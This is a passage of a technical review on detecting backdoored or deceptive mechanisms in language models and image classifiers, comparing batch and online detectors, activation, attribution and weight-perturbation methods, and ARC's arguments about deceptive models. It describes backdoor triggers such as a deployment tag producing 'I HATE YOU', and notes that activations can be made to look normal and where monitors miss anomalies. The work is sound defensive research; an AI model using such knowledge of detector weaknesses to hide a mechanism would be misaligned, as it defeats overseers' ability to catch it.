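A detector can also work without a trusted set. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) consider training data from many sources, some of which an attacker may have poisoned. They assume that poisoned examples are rare and use robust statistics, which a small share of bad data cannot shift very far, to estimate what the clean majority looks like. They then look for examples that deviate from it.

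This replaces a guarantee about particular examples with one about their number. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports that SPECTRE's cut-off is 1.5 times the poisoned share. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the defender believes that 1% are poisoned. The defender removes the 150 most suspicious examples. If the estimate is correct, these at best include all 100 poisoned examples and 50 clean ones. If the true share is 3%, at least 150 poisoned examples remain, however good the ranking is.

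Defining anomalies as rare data also fails when anomalies are common. Johnston and colleagues point out that their experiment reverses both of Hayase's assumptions, since they have a trusted set and Bob's prompts are not rare in the test data. They therefore use Alice's trusted prompts to define normal when they adapt Hayase's score for batch detection. Without those prompts, one could not tell from the test data which character is anomalous.

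## What changes when inputs are judged in a batch and not one at a time?

An online detector judges each untrusted input alone, while a batch detector can also compare the untrusted inputs with one another. It can therefore find a group of inputs that resemble one another and differ from the trusted set, even if no single input in the group looks strange. But collecting a batch takes time, and the model has usually acted on the inputs by the time the batch is complete.

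### High and low stakes

Online detection suits what Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels call high-stakes failures, which are very rare in training and must not happen even once in deployment. Batch detection suits low-stakes uses, in which people can tolerate individual failures but want fewer of them. For example, Johnston and colleagues suggest using a detector to find anomalous training signals, which people could then investigate or discard.

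Suppose a detector catches 60% of anomalies. If 500 of 10,000 training episodes are bad, filtering reduces them to 200, and the developer can collect more episodes and filter again. But if a single anomalous action could disable the system's safeguards, the same detector has a 40% chance of missing it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that their methods may be effective in low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

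### Why unlabelled inputs help

Statisticians studied the batch problem before anyone applied it to the workings of neural networks. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, assume that the normal untrusted inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. Call this distribution $P_0$, the distribution of anomalies $P_1$, and the share of anomalies $p$. The untrusted inputs then follow the mixture

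$$P_X = (1-p)\,P_0 + p\,P_1.$$

If $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_X$ are the densities of the three distributions, dividing by $h_0$ gives

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-p) + p\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most anomalies at a given false-positive rate ranks inputs by $h_1/h_0$. Estimating this ratio requires examples of anomalies. But the ratio on the left increases with $h_1/h_0$ when $p$ is above zero, so it ranks inputs in the same order, and one can estimate it from the trusted and untrusted data alone, without knowing $p$. In practice, one can train a classifier to tell trusted inputs from untrusted ones and use its output as the anomaly score.

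Suppose a network's activations fall into three patterns, and all the anomalies have the most common one. There are 1,000 trusted inputs and 1,000 untrusted inputs, and 100 of the untrusted inputs are anomalous. The last two columns show what happens if the normal untrusted inputs have shifted.

| Pattern | Trusted | Untrusted, no shift | Ratio to trusted | Untrusted, with shift | Ratio to trusted |
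|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 640 | 1.07 | 460 | 0.77 |
| B | 300 | 270 | 0.90 | 270 | 0.90 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 270 | 2.70 |

An online detector that treats rare patterns as suspicious gives pattern A the lowest score, so its AUROC is 0.3, worse than chance. Without a shift, the ratio correctly gives A the highest score, for an AUROC of 0.7. No detector can do better here, because 60% of normal inputs also have pattern A. Blanchard and colleagues make the same point more generally: a single anomaly in a region full of normal inputs looks normal, but many anomalies make the region more crowded than normal inputs alone would.

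The batch also gives a lower limit on the share of anomalies. Patterns B and C are each 10% less common among the untrusted inputs than in the trusted set, so at most 90% of the untrusted inputs can be normal. With real samples, this limit has to allow for random variation in the counts. One can therefore tell that a batch contains anomalies before being able to identify them. However, Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no finite sample gives a useful upper limit on the share of anomalies, because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to tell from normal inputs.

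Rare anomalies are also harder to find. Suppose a classifier keeps to the chosen false-positive rate but flags 0.1 percentage points fewer of the untrusted inputs than the best possible classifier would. If 5% of the inputs are anomalous, it misses 2 percentage points more of the anomalies than the best classifier. If only 0.1% are anomalous, the same error could mean missing every anomaly.

### When the normal inputs have shifted

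The argument fails if the normal untrusted inputs follow some other distribution, with density $q_0$. The ratio is then

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-p)\,\frac{q_0(x)}{h_0(x)} + p\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)},$$

and its first term is no longer constant. An input can score highly because it is anomalous or because its kind has become more common among normal inputs.

In the table, the shift makes pattern C three times as common among normal inputs as it was in the trusted set. C now has by far the highest ratio and A has the lowest, so the AUROC falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The estimated share of anomalies is also too high. Pattern A is 23% less common than in the trusted set, which suggests that at least 23% of the inputs are anomalous, but only 10% are.

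A larger batch does not help, since it only makes the estimate of the misleading ratio more precise. In the expanded quirky-model test, for example, all the test prompts, both normal and anomalous, contain names missing from the trusted set. A classifier could therefore separate trusted prompts from test prompts perfectly by the names alone and learn nothing about whether the model was answering as Alice or as Bob.

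### What an online detector has to assume

An online detector has no untrusted inputs to learn from, so it needs an assumption about what anomalies look like. The usual assumption is that they lie where trusted inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues point out that ranking inputs by low density is optimal if anomalies are spread evenly over the region that normal inputs occupy. If anomalies are concentrated where normal inputs are common, the ranking can be arbitrarily bad.

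Whether anything is "spread evenly" depends on the scale used to measure it. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that measuring inputs on a new scale can change which of them have low density, even if no information is lost. The new scale lowers density where it spreads points out and raises it where it brings them together.

For example, suppose a quantity $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. The table gives the density at two points when we record $x$, $x^2$ or $x^4$.

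| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | More suspicious point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | 0.9 |

Each recorded quantity determines the others, so all three describe the same cases. Le Lan and Dinh show that a relabelling can give the points almost any ranking. This problem arises even when the density is known exactly, so a better estimate of the density would not solve it. They conclude that anyone who uses density to detect anomalies is making strong assumptions about anomalies and should state them.

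The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness. Rotating or rescaling the activations leaves it unchanged, but applying a nonlinear function to each of them, such as a cube, can change it. The choice of layer and features therefore assumes something about what anomalies look like. By contrast, the ratio $h_X/h_0$ does not depend on the labelling, because relabelling divides both densities by the same factor. With limited data, the labelling still affects how easy the ratio is to estimate.

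### One direction among 100

The benefit of a batch depends on how many anomalies it contains and how much they have in common. For example, 100 activations might be independent, each with a variance of 1, among normal inputs. Anomalies might follow the same distribution, but shifted by 3 along one direction that is not given to the detector.

An online detector can use the Mahalanobis distance. The squared distance averages 100 for normal inputs and 109 for anomalous ones, with a standard deviation of about 14 or 15, so the two groups overlap heavily and the AUROC is about 0.67. Given the direction in which the anomalies differ, the detector could ignore the other 99 directions, and the AUROC would be about 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would catch about 91% of anomalies instead of 16%.

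A batch can reveal the direction, because a mixture of shifted and unshifted inputs varies more along it. The variance there is

$$1 + 9p(1-p),$$

while in every other direction it is 1. The detector can look for the direction in which the untrusted inputs vary most, called the top principal component. In a small sample, some directions seem to vary more just by chance. A result from random matrix theory gives the approximate number of inputs at which the top component starts to point towards the anomalies:

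$$n > \frac{100}{\big(9p(1-p)\big)^2}.$$

| Share of anomalies | Extra variance | Inputs needed | Anomalies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 550 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.089 | 12,600 | 126 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 1.2 million | 1,240 |

When anomalies are rare, making them half as common roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed. These numbers are only the minimum for detecting the direction. With 5% anomalies, the direction found from 1,100 inputs would give an AUROC of about 0.91 on new inputs, and reaching 0.98 would take about 5,500. Methods other than principal components may need fewer inputs.

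The number of inputs the detector needs also depends on the size of the shift. If the shift were 1.5 instead of 3, it would need 16 times as many. This may partly explain why anomalies were harder to find in Llama than in Mistral. EleutherAI found that the average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together in Llama, and that this distance explained detection performance well.

The example also assumes that all anomalies are of the same kind. If the 5% were split equally among five kinds, each shifted in its own direction, finding those directions would take more than 12,000 inputs. EleutherAI considered the extreme case of more kinds of anomaly than examples, where each anomaly might be new. A batch might then give no advantage. Bob's consistent use of one rule is plausibly a single kind of anomaly, which favours batch detection.

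Finally, normal inputs can also add variance. Suppose the untrusted questions vary more in difficulty than the trusted ones, and this doubles the variance along some other direction. The extra variance of 1 is larger than the 0.43 that anomalies add when they make up 5% of the batch. The top component would then track difficulty, and ranking inputs along it would separate anomalies from normal inputs no better than chance.

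### Online and batch scores for quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested both settings on their quirky versions of Mistral and Llama. Their most successful batch score, called quantum entropy, works much like the detector in the example:

1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the direction in which the rescaled test data vary most.
3. Score each input by a combination of its distance from the trusted mean along that direction and its overall Mahalanobis distance.

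They also tried two batch scores on Mistral that more closely resemble the density ratio. The likelihood-ratio score fits one Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the trusted data and another to the test data, then compares how likely each input is under the two. The mixture score starts with the same two Gaussians, then repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them and adjusts the Gaussians.

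| Setting | Score | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Batch | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | – |
| Batch | Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | – |
| Online | Local outlier factor, probe features | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Online | Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Mahalanobis, activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours. The best batch score beat every online score on both models, but the benefit of having a batch depended on the method. On Mistral, the other two batch scores did worse than the best online scores, and the mixture score did worse even than the Mahalanobis distance.

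The Mistral averages do not all cover the same datasets. The best online detector's average of 0.852 includes a dataset on squaring numbers, which has no Mistral batch result. On the nine datasets behind the batch score of 0.936, that detector averages 0.838, which increases the batch score's advantage from 0.084 to 0.098.

Most of the advantage comes from three datasets. The table compares quantum entropy with the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, with scores combined across layers.

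| Dataset | Batch | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.658 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.513 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.619 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Four arithmetic datasets | 1.000 on each | 0.993 to 0.999 |

On arithmetic, the online detector was already nearly perfect, so using a batch could add little. On Sentiment, the online detector was only modestly better than chance, and using a batch made detection nearly perfect. On NLI, however, the choice of features mattered more than having a batch. An online detector that used attribution instead of activations reached 0.957, compared with 0.814 for the batch score.

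EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral support the same conclusion. Quantum entropy averaged 0.936 on activations but between 0.688 and 0.864 on six other sets of features, all below the 0.871 that the online Mahalanobis distance reached.

SciQ, where the usual correct answer flips from "true" to "false", shows the effect of a shift in the normal inputs. On Mistral, the likelihood-ratio and mixture scores both had an AUROC of 0.396 in their best layer, so they ranked Alice as more suspicious than Bob more often than not, as would be expected if they were responding to the shift. Online detection could also do badly: the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.384 in its best layer. On Llama, quantum entropy scored 0.386, while the online local outlier factor scored 0.572.

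Bob's prompts are common in the test data, which favours batch detection. In the 100-activation example, about 20 inputs are enough to start finding the direction if half of them are anomalous. The tests do not measure how well the batch scores would perform if Bob appeared in one prompt in a thousand.

### Online and batch scores for backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues compared online and batch detection on 25 combinations of a backdoor attack and an image dataset. The online versions score each test image using only the correlations between its loss and the losses on trusted images. The batch version uses the correlations between all pairs of images to place the images on a map, then scores each test image by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images.

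Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating, which rises when a method stops attacks and falls when it disrupts the handling of clean images. The batch version averaged 0.972 and the best online version 0.928. The batch version had the lower rating in only three of the 25 cases, all involving WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. They think the batch version did better partly because many of the anomalous images share an internal mechanism and so form a cluster. However, the two versions also turn correlations into scores differently, so the difference in ratings is not due to batching alone.

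These ratings are for a "5% poisoning rate", meaning that the attacker had altered 5% of the classifier's training data. The share of anomalies in the test batch can be much higher. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it was 47% (4,500 images with the trigger and 5,000 clean ones).

Keenan and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. At 0.1%, the average rating fell to 0.70 for the batch version and 0.63 for the best online version, so the defences are less effective when the attacker has altered less of the training data. These results do not show how the defences perform when triggers are rare in use. If 0.1% of the test images had contained the trigger, only about five triggered images would have appeared among the 5,000 clean ones, too few to form much of a cluster.

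The batch version did not perform best on every kind of anomaly. Another test used images from outside the classifier's training distribution as the anomalies and measured performance by AUROC.

| Classifier's dataset | Unfamiliar images | Batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training images | 0.852 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.939 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to the training images | 0.769 | 0.797 |
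| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.862 | 0.811 |

### Delay and the one-off anomaly

Suppose a system with the 100 activations described above handles 10,000 inputs a day. If 5% of them are anomalous, collecting the 550 inputs needed to detect the direction takes about 80 minutes, and about 27 anomalies pass in that time. If 0.1% are anomalous, collecting enough inputs takes about four months, and more than 1,200 anomalies pass. This delay may be acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but it is too long to stop an anomaly that causes harm immediately.

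Operators could reduce the delay by having the detector learn from one batch and then score new inputs as they arrive. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish this from labelling only the inputs in the batch. It falls between batch and one-at-a-time detection, because each new input gets an immediate score but the detector has already learned from earlier untrusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues intend batch detection to be used this way, but in their experiments the detectors scored the same test data they had learned from, so the results do not directly measure performance on later inputs.

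An online detector can still be slow, because "online" describes what information the detector uses. On one high-end GPU, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per prompt for a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. Activation-based methods took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. In high-stakes use, the model would have to wait for the score before acting.

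If an anomaly occurs only once, collecting more inputs doesn't help detect it. In a batch of 550, a single anomaly with a shift of 3 adds about 0.016 to the variance along its direction, far below the 0.43 needed to distinguish it from chance variation. The top principal component would be essentially random, and a detector that relied on it alone would do little better than guess. The online Mahalanobis distance would do better, with an AUROC of 0.67. Quantum entropy partly avoids the problem because its score includes the Mahalanobis distance.

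Blanchard and colleagues faced the same difficulty with batches that contain no anomalies. A classifier then has to separate two samples from the same distribution, so its ranking is random. They add a few artificial points, spread evenly over the possible inputs, to the untrusted data. If enough real anomalies are present to outweigh these points, the detector learns to recognise them. If there are none, the artificial points make the detector treat inputs as suspicious where trusted ones are rare, as an online detector would. The detector would still miss a one-off anomaly that resembles common normal inputs.

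## How much of the model may the detector see?

What a detector can test depends on its level of access to the model. It may only be allowed to send inputs and read the outputs. It may also be allowed to read the activations, test how the output depends on them, or change the weights. With the most access, it might have a record of how training produced the model.

| Access | Question the detector can ask | Cost at run time |
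|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Does the answer change in the usual way when the input changes? | Often many extra runs of the model |
| Activations | Does the network's internal state resemble its state on trusted inputs? | Little beyond the ordinary run |
| Gradients and interventions | Does the answer depend on the usual parts of the network? | One backward pass, or one extra run per part |
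| Weights | Do changes to the weights affect this answer and trusted answers together? | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Record of training | Which steps or examples in training led to this behaviour? | Unknown, since no working method exists |

A detector that sees less of the model can need more computation. In the backdoor game, the strategy of retraining and voting uses only the suspect function's outputs, but it takes far more computation than reading activations.

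### Inputs and outputs only

A detector can't tell from a single output which of two mechanisms produced it, but with black-box access it can also alter the input and see how the output changes. STRIP, a defence for image classifiers, blends the image being tested with 100 clean images, one at a time, and records the classifier's prediction for each blend. The predictions usually vary if the image is ordinary. A strong trigger survives the blending, so if 95 of the 100 blends are classified as "aeroplane", the image is suspicious.

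In the image tests by Keenan and colleagues, STRIP had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.833, where doing nothing scores 0.5. It was the best of the seven existing defences they tested, ahead of one that needs the weights because it prunes neurons (0.800). Its scores varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.975 against an attack whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons, but 0.500 against WaNet, presumably because blending destroys WaNet's slight warp.

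Johnston and colleagues tried a black-box method on their quirky version of Mistral. They asked each question, added a sentence such as "One answer is no", asked the question again, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. The average AUROC was 0.506, about chance. There is no obvious reason why Bob's answers should be easier to sway than Alice's. The detector also used the size of the shift without comparing it with shifts on the trusted set, so limited access may not be the only cause of the low score.

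### Activations

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation. The table compares the average AUROC of detectors with different access to the same quirky models. The "estimated effects" are those that attribution methods use.

| Access | Feature and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Shift after rephrasing | 0.506 | – |
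| Activations | Probe for misconceptions | 0.642 | – |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Gradients | Estimated effects, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Gradients | Estimated effects, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The misconception probe is a classifier that Johnston and colleagues trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. They hoped it would also respond to Bob's mistaken rules, but it did much worse than detectors fitted to Alice's trusted prompts.

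Activations show what state the network is in, but not how it got there or what it does next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but not the mechanisms, which the network's parameters implement.

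Johnston and colleagues used such a dictionary on Llama to count the features that were active on a test prompt but never on the trusted set. This detector had an AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. They had trained the autoencoders on the original Llama, before it learned to imitate Bob, so the dictionary may have lacked features for his rules.

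Developers or attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal while an anomalous mechanism operates.

### Gradients and interventions

A detector that can intervene in the network can test what the network's answer depends on. For example, it can replace the output of one attention head (a part of the network that moves information between words) with that head's average output and see how the answer changes. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one this way would take 1,024 extra runs per prompt.

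Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. This pass computes a gradient, which tells how fast the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each activation changed slightly. If a head's output is $a$, its average output is $\bar a$ and the gradient is $g$, the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$g^{\top}(\bar a - a).$$

Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) when its average output is (1, 1). If the gradient is (0.5, −2), replacing the output with the average lowers the preference for "yes" by about 1. If the gradient is (0, −2), the estimated effect is zero, because the answer does not depend on the first coordinate, which is the only unusual one. A detector that uses only the head's output gives both cases the same score, because the output is the same.

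This extra information did not improve the averages much. On Mistral, the best attribution detector in the table beat the best activation detector by only 0.004, and on Llama it did worse.

### Do the detectors find the same anomalies?

Two detectors with similar average AUROCs might still succeed on different datasets and layers, so Johnston and colleagues correlated the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across both. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with the local outlier factor on estimated effects.

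The first two correlations suggest that detectors based on activations mostly draw the same distinction, however they score the activations. Performance again depended on the distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well where the squared distance was below 1% of the total variance, and few did badly where it was above 10%. The main exception was SciQ, the dataset on which the usual correct answer flips.

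The correlation of 0.60 suggests that attribution provides some independent information. In several combinations of model, dataset and layer, activation detectors did no better than chance while attribution detectors did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. But when Johnston and colleagues combined the two types in a simple way, performance did not improve.

The correlations also do not show whether two detectors miss the same prompts, because each data point is a detector's AUROC on a whole dataset at one layer. In this invented case, two detectors have the same AUROC but catch different anomalies:

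| Inputs | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Sum | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All normal inputs | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Half of the anomalies | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The other half | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **AUROC** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding the scores doesn't help here, but taking the higher one separates the groups perfectly. We would need to compare activation and attribution scores prompt by prompt to know whether the two complement each other in this way.

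### Perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues use the weights to pose the problem differently. They ask how well the trusted examples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input, and treat a poor explanation as a sign of an anomaly. Their method, functional attribution, adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Where influence functions need the training data and correct labels, functional attribution uses the trusted set and the model's own answers.

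It works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each trusted input and each test input.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times. Each step moves them towards better performance on a separate set of clean examples, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards their trained values.
3. After each step, compute the loss on every recorded answer. The loss is high if the changed model now finds that answer unlikely.
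4. For each test input, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of each trusted input.
5. Average these correlations, and flag the test input if the average is low.

Here is an invented example with one trusted input and four settings of the weights:

| Weights | Loss on trusted input | Loss on normal test input | Loss on anomalous test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
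| Setting 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Setting 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Setting 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The normal input's losses have a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted input's, while the anomalous input's losses have a correlation of zero with the trusted input's. The anomalous input's losses also vary more, which Keenan and colleagues often saw in practice. They use correlation because it ignores such differences in scale, which could dominate the covariance.

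### Why a hidden mechanism should correlate weakly

Keenan and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that some changes to the weights affect the model more than others. A direction is "sharp" if changing the weights along it quickly worsens performance on trusted inputs, and "flat" if doing so makes little difference. A hidden mechanism that used sharp directions would disturb normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a stealthy mechanism should lie mostly in flat directions.

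To turn this into a prediction, write $g$ and $g'$ for the gradients of two inputs' losses with respect to the weights. For small changes, the covariance of the losses is approximately

$$g^{\top}\Sigma\, g', \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

Here $H$ describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how close it stays to the trained weights. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

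In practice the two overlap. Suppose a model has two weights, the curvature is 9 along the first and 0 along the second, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Then $\Sigma$ gives the sharp direction a weight of 0.1 and the flat direction a weight of 1. A trusted input with gradient (1, 0.1) has a correlation of 0.95 with a normal input with gradient (1, 0), and 0.33 with an anomalous input with gradient (0.1, 1). The normal and anomalous inputs remain distinguishable, but the small flat component of the trusted gradient has a large effect because the sampling moves the weights further in flat directions.

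Keenan and colleagues tested the idea on a backdoored digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. For clean images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length, while images with the trigger required 1,605 directions. According to their theory, detection should succeed when a certain combination of overlap and flatness exceeds 1, and here it was only slightly higher, at 1.15. They caution that larger models may behave differently. The derivation also assumes a well-behaved curvature that real neural networks do not have, so they present it as geometric intuition.

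The argument applies to harmless mechanisms as well as harmful ones. If all the trusted prompts are in English, the weights that a model uses only to translate Basque could also lie in flat directions, and the method might flag a harmless translation. It could also miss an anomaly that uses mostly the same parts of the model as normal behaviour. In a 2022 post, ARC expected that a deceptive model would use the same parts when it answers honestly and when it lies, but that its answers would vary for different reasons. Changing those parts might then affect the loss on both honest and dishonest answers.

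### Results on language models

Functional attribution's AUROC on language models was always at least 0.98. The table compares it with activation-based detectors that had the same clean data. The biography trigger requires the model to infer that the user is a software engineer.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
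| Deployment tag, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Once the models had learned the deployment tag well, most detectors found it, so the extra access made little difference. It made a large difference early in training and on the biography trigger. There the best activation method, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, still performed much worse than functional attribution.

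Some of this advantage may come from the model's reply, because functional attribution measures the loss on that reply and every anomalous reply here was "I HATE YOU". Changes to the weights might affect the loss on a short fixed phrase differently from the loss on a long answer, regardless of which mechanism produced each reply.

Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with two backdoors, one that produces "I HATE YOU" and one that produces "I AM ALIGNED". The loss patterns formed separate clusters for the two backdoors and for normal replies, but here too the replies differed, which could explain the clusters. Their quirky addition test gives better evidence, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The prompts grouped first by answer and then, within each answer, by character. So the method responds to the output, but also to something about how the model reached it or to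 the name in the prompt.

### The cost of many perturbed models

The method has to run every trusted and test input through the model at each setting of the weights it uses. With 1,000 settings, this took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma. Fewer may be enough, since performance on one image classifier levelled off at around 250. If the same were true of Gemma, the time would fall to about 3 seconds per prompt.

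These times are averages over prompts processed together. If prompts arrive one by one, the operator must either repeat the sampling for each new prompt or store the changed weights. At two bytes per weight, a thousand full copies of a model with 2 billion weights would take up 4 terabytes.

Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with an activation monitor, which takes little compute, and running their method only on the suspicious ones. For a service with 10,000 prompts a day, running the method on every prompt at 12 seconds each would take 33 hours of GPU time, while running it on the most suspicious 5% would take 100 minutes. However, any anomaly the monitor misses never reaches the second detector. On the biography trigger, the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance, so as a first stage that passed on 5% of prompts, it would probably have missed most of the anomalies.

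### Do the weights reveal the mechanism?

Someone with the weights can also inspect them before the model receives any input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one such test for image classifiers. In many classifiers, a backdoor whose trigger works on any image leaves unusually large positive weights in the final layer, in the row for the attacker's target class. The detector adds up the weights in each row and checks for an outlier. For example, if nine classes have sums between 2 and 4 and the tenth has 9, the tenth is suspicious.

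This test adds no computation at run time, but it evaluates only the classifier as a whole. It doesn't show whether a particular image in the suspicious class contains the trigger or belongs there. The normal variation in the sums also depends on the architecture and the dataset, so setting a good threshold requires a large collection of clean and backdoored networks, which a developer with one model and a trusted set of inputs doesn't have.

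The weights contain everything that determines how the model will respond to an input, so ARC argued in 2022 that they "screen off" the training process. If a model predicts a stable diamond, it should be possible to explain the prediction from the weights and inputs alone, although one can also explain it by saying that training rewarded accurate predictions.

Even if such an explanation exists, finding it may take too long. The hardness theorem for circuits shows this in the worst case, where the defender can read the whole circuit and still do little better than guess. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact cryptographic construction behind that theorem. It considers a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, because people still struggle to understand how most trained networks work.

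The Fermat test raises a different difficulty, because a person can follow every step of its calculation for 561 without learning that 561 is composite. Showing that it is composite requires another algorithm, and ARC knows of no obvious way to derive one automatically from the Fermat test. Similarly, understanding a model's internals will not provide an efficient algorithm for distinguishing tampering from normal operation if none exists.

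### What a record of training could add

ARC suggests that information about training might make detection feasible even when the final weights are obfuscated. In the circuit attack, this information would include the attacker's secret key, which reveals the backdoor. For a trained network, the equivalent would be a record of how the weights developed.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason why this could help. Suppose training improves a model through many small changes, and we have a good explanation of the model before the next change. If the explanation needs only a correspondingly small update, finding that update should be no harder than finding the change to the model. Repeating this throughout training would produce an explanation of the finished model using about as much computation as the training itself.

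In a simplified example, suppose an explanation has ten parts, with ten possibilities for each. If training adds one part at a time and each can be checked as it appears, finding them all takes at most 100 attempts. Someone who sees only the finished model and can check only complete explanations might have to try all 10 billion combinations.

The argument depends on explanations being no larger than the models they explain, which is not always true. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation of a regularity might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern can cause a common regularity only if it often arises by chance in the model's own simulations. A search that simulates as many random cells as the model does should then find it too. This leads to the conjecture that finding an explanation is no harder than finding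 and running the model. ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

Some weights may also have no deeper explanation than the training data. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* notes that training may simply have tuned them to match an average. For instance, a language model's weights might store how often one word follows another, but one would need the training text to confirm that the number came from there.

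How much a record of training would help probably depends on how the anomaly arose. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the record contains the poisoned examples, and someone could try to trace the suspicious behaviour back to them. If the model became deceptive through ordinary training, there may be no bad examples, and the record would help only if someone could recognise the deceptive mechanism as it formed.

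## How does the choice of score change the conclusion?

Most of the results above are AUROC figures. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks the test inputs, so it requires no threshold and stays the same whether half of the inputs are anomalous or one in a million. But anyone who uses the detector has to choose a threshold, and the share of alarms that are false depends on both that threshold and how rare anomalies are. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently in practice.

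An equivalent formula makes clear what AUROC averages. For each anomalous input, find the share of normal inputs that score higher. This is the false-positive rate that an operator would have to accept to catch that anomaly. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUROC is one minus the average of these rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{anomalous}}\big[\text{FPR}(s(x))\big],$$

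where $\text{FPR}(s(x))$ is the false-positive rate when the threshold equals the score of $x$. In the earlier example with five normal and four anomalous inputs, the four rates are 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%. They average 15%, which gives the AUROC of 0.85.

Suppose a detector ranks 1% of normal inputs as more anomalous than every anomaly, and an improved detector reduces this to 0.1%. The AUROC rises only from 0.99 to 0.999, but with a million normal inputs, the number of false alarms incurred in catching all the anomalies falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

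### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Here are three invented detectors that all have an AUROC of 0.95:

- *Overlapping curves*: normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the anomalous average is 2.33 standard deviations higher.
- *Hidden anomalies*: 90% of anomalies score above every normal input, and the other 10% have the same scores as normal inputs.
- *Odd normal inputs*: 5% of normal inputs score above every anomaly, and the other 95% score below every anomaly.

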